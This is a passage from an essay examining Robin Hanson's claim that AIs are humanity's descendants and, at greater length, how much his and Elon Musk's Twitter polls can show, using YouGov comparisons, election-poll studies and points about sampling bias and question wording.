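*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, objects that Hanson's definition of descendants confuses DNA with culture. The two are passed down differently, and what helps one spread can hinder the other. AIs might carry on our culture while human DNA dies out. A person who resists this is defending one lineage against another, and that is not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that the gut bacteria we excrete also seem to qualify as descendants under Hanson's definition.

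Hanson accepts odd cases like this. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* uses the term as the general theory of Darwinian selection does, for the similar things that something causes to exist in the future. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, those are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop moving. Hanson also counts a novel and the authors it influences as descendants.

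A reader replied that calling AIs our descendants doesn't give anyone a reason to care about them. People care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and neither leads them to care about AIs. This seems right, and Aaronson made a similar point when he told Hanson that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which partialities we should have.

The LessWrong critique says that AIs would be welcome as descendants if they really did inherit things like love and friendship, but that nobody knows how to build such AIs. It describes a hypothetical machine that alters human eggs and sperm so that the resulting children care only about building pyramids. Parents who refused to use it wouldn't be enslaving their children, and the critique argues that people who try to give AIs decent values aren't enslaving the AIs either.

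Hanson doesn't think all descendants deserve equal support. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says that the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our help, seem likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. An AI that killed everybody's grandchildren would do great harm to our other descendants, so even someone who accepts his definition of descendants has good reason to fear it.

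## What polls of one person's followers can and cannot show

Soon after Hanson started running Twitter polls, critics began calling them "meaningless", "worthless" or "unscientific" and saying he should collect only the sort of data that a social science journal would publish. Much of his reply, *It's All Data*, is right, but it applies less well to his AI polls, because he wants those to show how many people hold a view and why.

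### Hanson's defence

Hanson starts from Bayesian decision theory, in which people revise the probabilities they assign to beliefs as evidence comes in. Any observation can count as evidence, even if it should change their minds only slightly. He adds that no single standard for "scientific" data applies to every field. Agricultural researchers record where their seeds and soil came from, but nobody expects them to test a representative sample of the world's farmland. Most laboratory studies of people also use convenience samples, in which researchers post an invitation and accept almost everyone who turns up.

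The comparison with laboratories is only partly fair. Experimenters often assign their subjects to different treatments at random, so even an unrepresentative group can show that a treatment has an effect, at least on people like them. A single Twitter poll only counts answers, without comparing groups given different treatments.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias accepted the data but objected to generalizing from it to most humans. Another said that a slant among the respondents matters most when it bears on the question, as when Hanson's mostly male followers answer polls related to #MeToo. Hanson replied that the results are still valid data once everyone knows about the slant. But readers can't correct for a slant if they know only that it exists and not how large it is. The slant certainly bears on the AI polls, given Hanson's long interest in foom.

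Hanson also invited doubters to poll their own followers with his questions, and complained that they almost never did. One commenter replied that few people have as many followers as he does. Another suggested that Hanson check his results himself with a paid sample from a site such as Mechanical Turk. This would cost money, but he has the most reason to check the polls because he is drawing conclusions from them.

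Zvi Mowshowitz, who also defends Twitter polls, has tried the check that Hanson recommends. In one poll, his followers reported struggling less than before. The businessman Patrick Collison had asked his own followers how stable other people seemed since the start of the pandemic, and they answered less stable. Mowshowitz then asked his followers Collison's exact question and got roughly the same result as Collison, so most of the disagreement came from the wording and little from the difference between the two audiences. A reader pointed out that some voters had followed the argument and might have voted to produce a match. Even so, the test took little effort and gave Mowshowitz information that neither original poll could have.

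Mowshowitz generally thinks that all evidence is useful if people handle it well. One of his readers objected that strong evidence often makes weak evidence irrelevant. If a good survey has already measured what Americans think, a Twitter poll that disagrees mostly shows how unusual its voters are. Because national surveys of attitudes to AI are available, Hanson's polls add little to anyone's estimate of what the public thinks.

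### Shares and correlations

Scott Alexander's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a limited defence of online surveys. He concedes that a skewed sample ruins estimates of how common something is. A survey of psychology students, for example, can't show what share of Americans own smartphones. But he thinks a skewed sample does much less damage when the question is whether two things go together. If the potassium in bananas made people cleverer, it would probably do so for students and for everyone else.

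Alexander admits that this can fail. At a good college, family income may be unrelated to obesity, because the students are mostly well off and eat in the same cafeteria. In the United States as a whole, poorer people are more likely to be obese, but worldwide they are thinner, because some of them are starving. He advises thinking hard about the mechanism and whether it would work the same way in other groups.

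By this standard, we can infer almost nothing about the share of the public who mainly fear foom from the share of Hanson's followers who do. His claim that fear of AI comes from fear of the future is about how two fears are related, so Alexander's defence might help it. But people who hate thinking about strange, distant futures are unlikely to follow someone who writes about them so often, so his polls probably miss many of the people his theory describes.

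This kind of selection can also create a relation among followers between two attitudes that are unrelated in the wider public. Suppose people follow Hanson either because they worry about AI or because they enjoy strange futures. Followers who don't worry about AI must then enjoy strange futures, while those who do worry may not. On average, the worried followers would seem less comfortable with strange futures than the others, as Hanson's theory predicts.

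### Measured errors

In December 2022 YouGov put nine of Elon Musk's Twitter polls to 1,000 American adults, weighted to match the country's adult citizens. YouGov's *Elon Musk Twitter Polls* (2022) gives separate figures for people with Twitter accounts and people who follow Musk. These are the shares who said yes to five of the questions, next to Musk's own results:

| Question | Musk's poll | All adults | Twitter users | Musk's followers |
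|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Musk's peace plan for Ukraine | 41% | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| Bring back Vine, a closed video app | 70% | 39% | 58% | 70% |
| Reinstate Donald Trump's account | 52% | 51% | 58% | 88% |
| Amnesty for suspended accounts | 72% | 58% | 69% | 90% |
| Pardon Julian Assange and Edward Snowden | 81% | 42% | 58% | 80% |

Across all the questions, Musk's results differed from YouGov's by an average of 16 points for all adults, 11 for Twitter users and 18 for Musk's followers. The match was worst for his followers, the group his polls might be expected to reflect best. On Ukraine, his result differed from YouGov's figure for his followers by 42 points.

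The most likely explanation for the 42-point gap is self-selection, since Musk's polls made the news and people who disliked his plan had a reason to come and vote against it. Bots may have voted too. Even if you knew exactly who follows someone, you wouldn't know who will answer a poll. YouGov had only about 140 of Musk's followers in its sample, so chance could move its figures by about eight points, and opinions may have changed in the weeks between some of the polls, but neither explains a gap this large.

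The Twitter poll on Trump probably came close to the national sample by luck, with 52% and 51% wanting him back. Since 88% of Musk's followers wanted him back, the people who voted can't have been a fair sample of those followers. They probably included enough of Trump's opponents to bring the total down to near the national figure.

Ordinary surveys also disagree with each other. When Musk asked Twitter users whether he should step down as head of the company, 57.5% said yes. CivicScience found that 60% of American adults agreed. HarrisX's *Majority of Twitter Users and Americans Want Elon Musk to Stay On* (2022) found that 53% wanted him to stay, and presented this as debunking Musk's poll. How accurate the Twitter poll looks therefore depends on which survey it is compared with.

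Paid online panels have a milder form of the same problem. In *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* (2026), the pollster Charlotte Swasey explains that most pollsters have moved from telephone calls to panels of people who sign up to take surveys. Pollsters can correct for age, race or gender, but much less easily for traits they don't observe. The same limitation applies to Rethink Priorities' survey, though its respondents didn't sign up because of Hanson.

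### Election polls and reweighting

Elections allow a stricter test, because the votes eventually get counted. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,753 Twitter polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, with about a million votes in total. In 2020 the median Twitter poll gave Trump 60%, against 43% in conventional polls. The most popular polls were the most biased. Among the top 15% by number of votes, Trump's median was 86%.

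*Election Polls on Social Media*, a related study by many of the same researchers, looked at 1,440 polls from 2020. Trump averaged 58% in these polls but won 46.8% of the real vote. The researchers found signs of several causes, including bots, very active accounts and an excess of Republicans among people who shared or liked the polls.

The researchers also asked 984 poll authors for their private vote counts. Only 22 replied, and 57% of the public votes across their polls were missing from the private count. This gap is weak evidence of fraud, because 40% of the votes were also missing in a test poll the researchers ran among their own colleagues, with no bought votes. The vote totals Hanson reports could therefore be quite different from the number of votes X considers genuine.

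Having more respondents doesn't fix any of this. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng's "big data paradox" is that more data from a biased source makes people more confident in a wrong answer. *Meng's Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll* (Jones, 2024) describes a poll Elon Musk ran in August 2024, which drew nearly 5.85 million votes and had Trump beating Kamala Harris by 73% to 27%. In November, Trump won slightly more than half of the votes cast for the two of them. The poll had overstated Trump's share by about 22 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of five people.

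Reweighting can greatly reduce a poll's error under the right conditions. Because the voters were anonymous, Scarano and colleagues used the people who had shared or liked each poll as stand-ins, and used software to guess their age, gender, politics and location. They then estimated how a poll's result changed with the make-up of this group, and calculated what the result would have been if the group had matched the electorate. This cut the error to 0.9 points for 2016 and 1.9 points for 2020.

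These results are impressive, but the researchers took the make-up of the electorate from exit polls, which a forecaster wouldn't have had before the election. Even so, their estimates for particular groups of voters were off by 8 to 10 points on average. The method also needed about a hundred polls on the same question, and errors rose sharply with fewer. The researchers concluded that a dozen polls would not be enough, even with many votes in each. Hanson usually asks each question once, and he has no election result to check a correction against on questions such as whether foom is the scariest thing about AI.

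UMass Amherst's *Can Public Support for US Presidential Candidates Be Accurately Estimated* (2024) describes an attempt to correct X polls on the 2024 race. In it, Przemyslaw Grabowicz complained that X had limited researchers' access to data since Musk bought it. He had taken a job in Dublin partly because European law makes such studies easier. In PsyPost's *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*, he said the bias was larger in 2024 than in either earlier election.

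Hanson's polls may well be less biased than the election polls, since his questions rarely become national news. But nobody has measured the error in his polls, and we can't estimate it from the election studies.

### Wording and missing questions

Even a perfect sample wouldn't fix a badly worded question. One of Musk's polls asked whether advertisers should support "freedom of speech" or "political 'correctness'", with scare quotes around "correctness". About 78% of Twitter respondents chose free speech, as did 79% of YouGov's weighted sample, including 65% of Joe Biden's voters. Both results mostly show that the question was leading.

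Respondents may also not understand a poll's terms. YouGov repeated Musk's question about Vine without explaining what Vine was, and only 770 of the 1,000 respondents answered, compared with 947 for the question about Trump's account. Those who had never heard of Vine could skip the question or guess. The term "foom" may have caused similar confusion in Hanson's poll.

The order of the answers may also matter. In the election polls with four options, Scarano and colleagues found that candidates nearer the top got more votes. This could be because people who post polls tend to list the main candidates first, and the effect was weak or absent in polls with two options. Hanson's AI polls probably had more than two options, and since the options weren't candidates, fame couldn't explain an order effect there.

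Readers can allow for these problems if they can see the question. A reader of Hanson's culture polls complained that he reported results without it, and his summary of the 2023 AI poll also omits it. This undermines his defence, because nobody can put a question to other followers without knowing what it was. By contrast, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who discussed a possible public backlash against AI reported 1,203 votes on a poll from an account with 124,000 followers, a response of about 1%, and described how those voters were likely to be biased. That poll was no more representative than Hanson's, but readers could judge much better how far to trust it.

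### Who fears both

Hanson's theory requires that the same people fear both AI and the future. Suppose 60% of voters in one of his Twitter polls said they feared AI, and 60% in another said they feared the distant future. The matching figures would not show that the same people had both fears, though they might look like support for his theory.

If the same 100 people voted in both polls, at least 20 of them must have both fears, because 60 and 60 make 120. At most, all 60 who fear AI also fear the future. If the two fears are unrelated, the expected number is 60% of 60, or 36. These cases have very different implications:

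| Share with both fears | Fear the future, among those who fear AI | Fear the future, among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 100% |
| 36% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row would support Hanson's theory. In the top row, everyone who is relaxed about AI fears the future, which would count strongly against it. The two polls would produce the same percentages in every case, so they could not distinguish between these cases. In practice they would show even less, because different people would vote in each poll.

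A better design would be a single Twitter poll offering the four combinations of the two fears: "both", "AI only", "future only" and "neither". Hanson already used this design in his partiality polls, and with it he would learn in a day, for free, how many of his followers have both fears.

A large overlap still wouldn't prove that one fear causes the other, because some people worry about most things, as the correlated ratings in the Clearer Thinking survey suggest. Hanson would need to show that fear of the future predicts fear of AI better than general anxiety does, which would take more questions than one Twitter poll can include.

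### Comparing questions

*It's All Data* is most persuasive about comparisons. If Hanson asks the same followers two versions of a question, many of the ways they differ from the public affect both results. For example, the median rose when he narrowed his question about the future after people's deaths to their own young relatives. The change in wording probably caused the rise, at least among his followers, because an unusual audience can't easily explain it.

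Such comparisons need many votes. With 1,000 votes in each poll, two shares near 50% have to differ by about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 120 votes in each, the typical number in some of Hanson's recent series, they have to differ by about 13. A repost may also bring new voters to only one of the polls. Ideally, X would show each version to a random half of his followers, as Mowshowitz's reader wished, but it doesn't offer this.

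Comparing polls over time is riskier because Hanson's following roughly tripled between his early polls and April 2023. A change in the answers could mean that people changed their minds or that different people were answering.

Twitter polls are also an easy way to find hypotheses worth testing properly. For example, there is no obvious reason why only Hanson's followers would worry more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned descendants. A researcher could test whether other people share this worry by asking half of a representative sample about AIs and the other half about human descendants.
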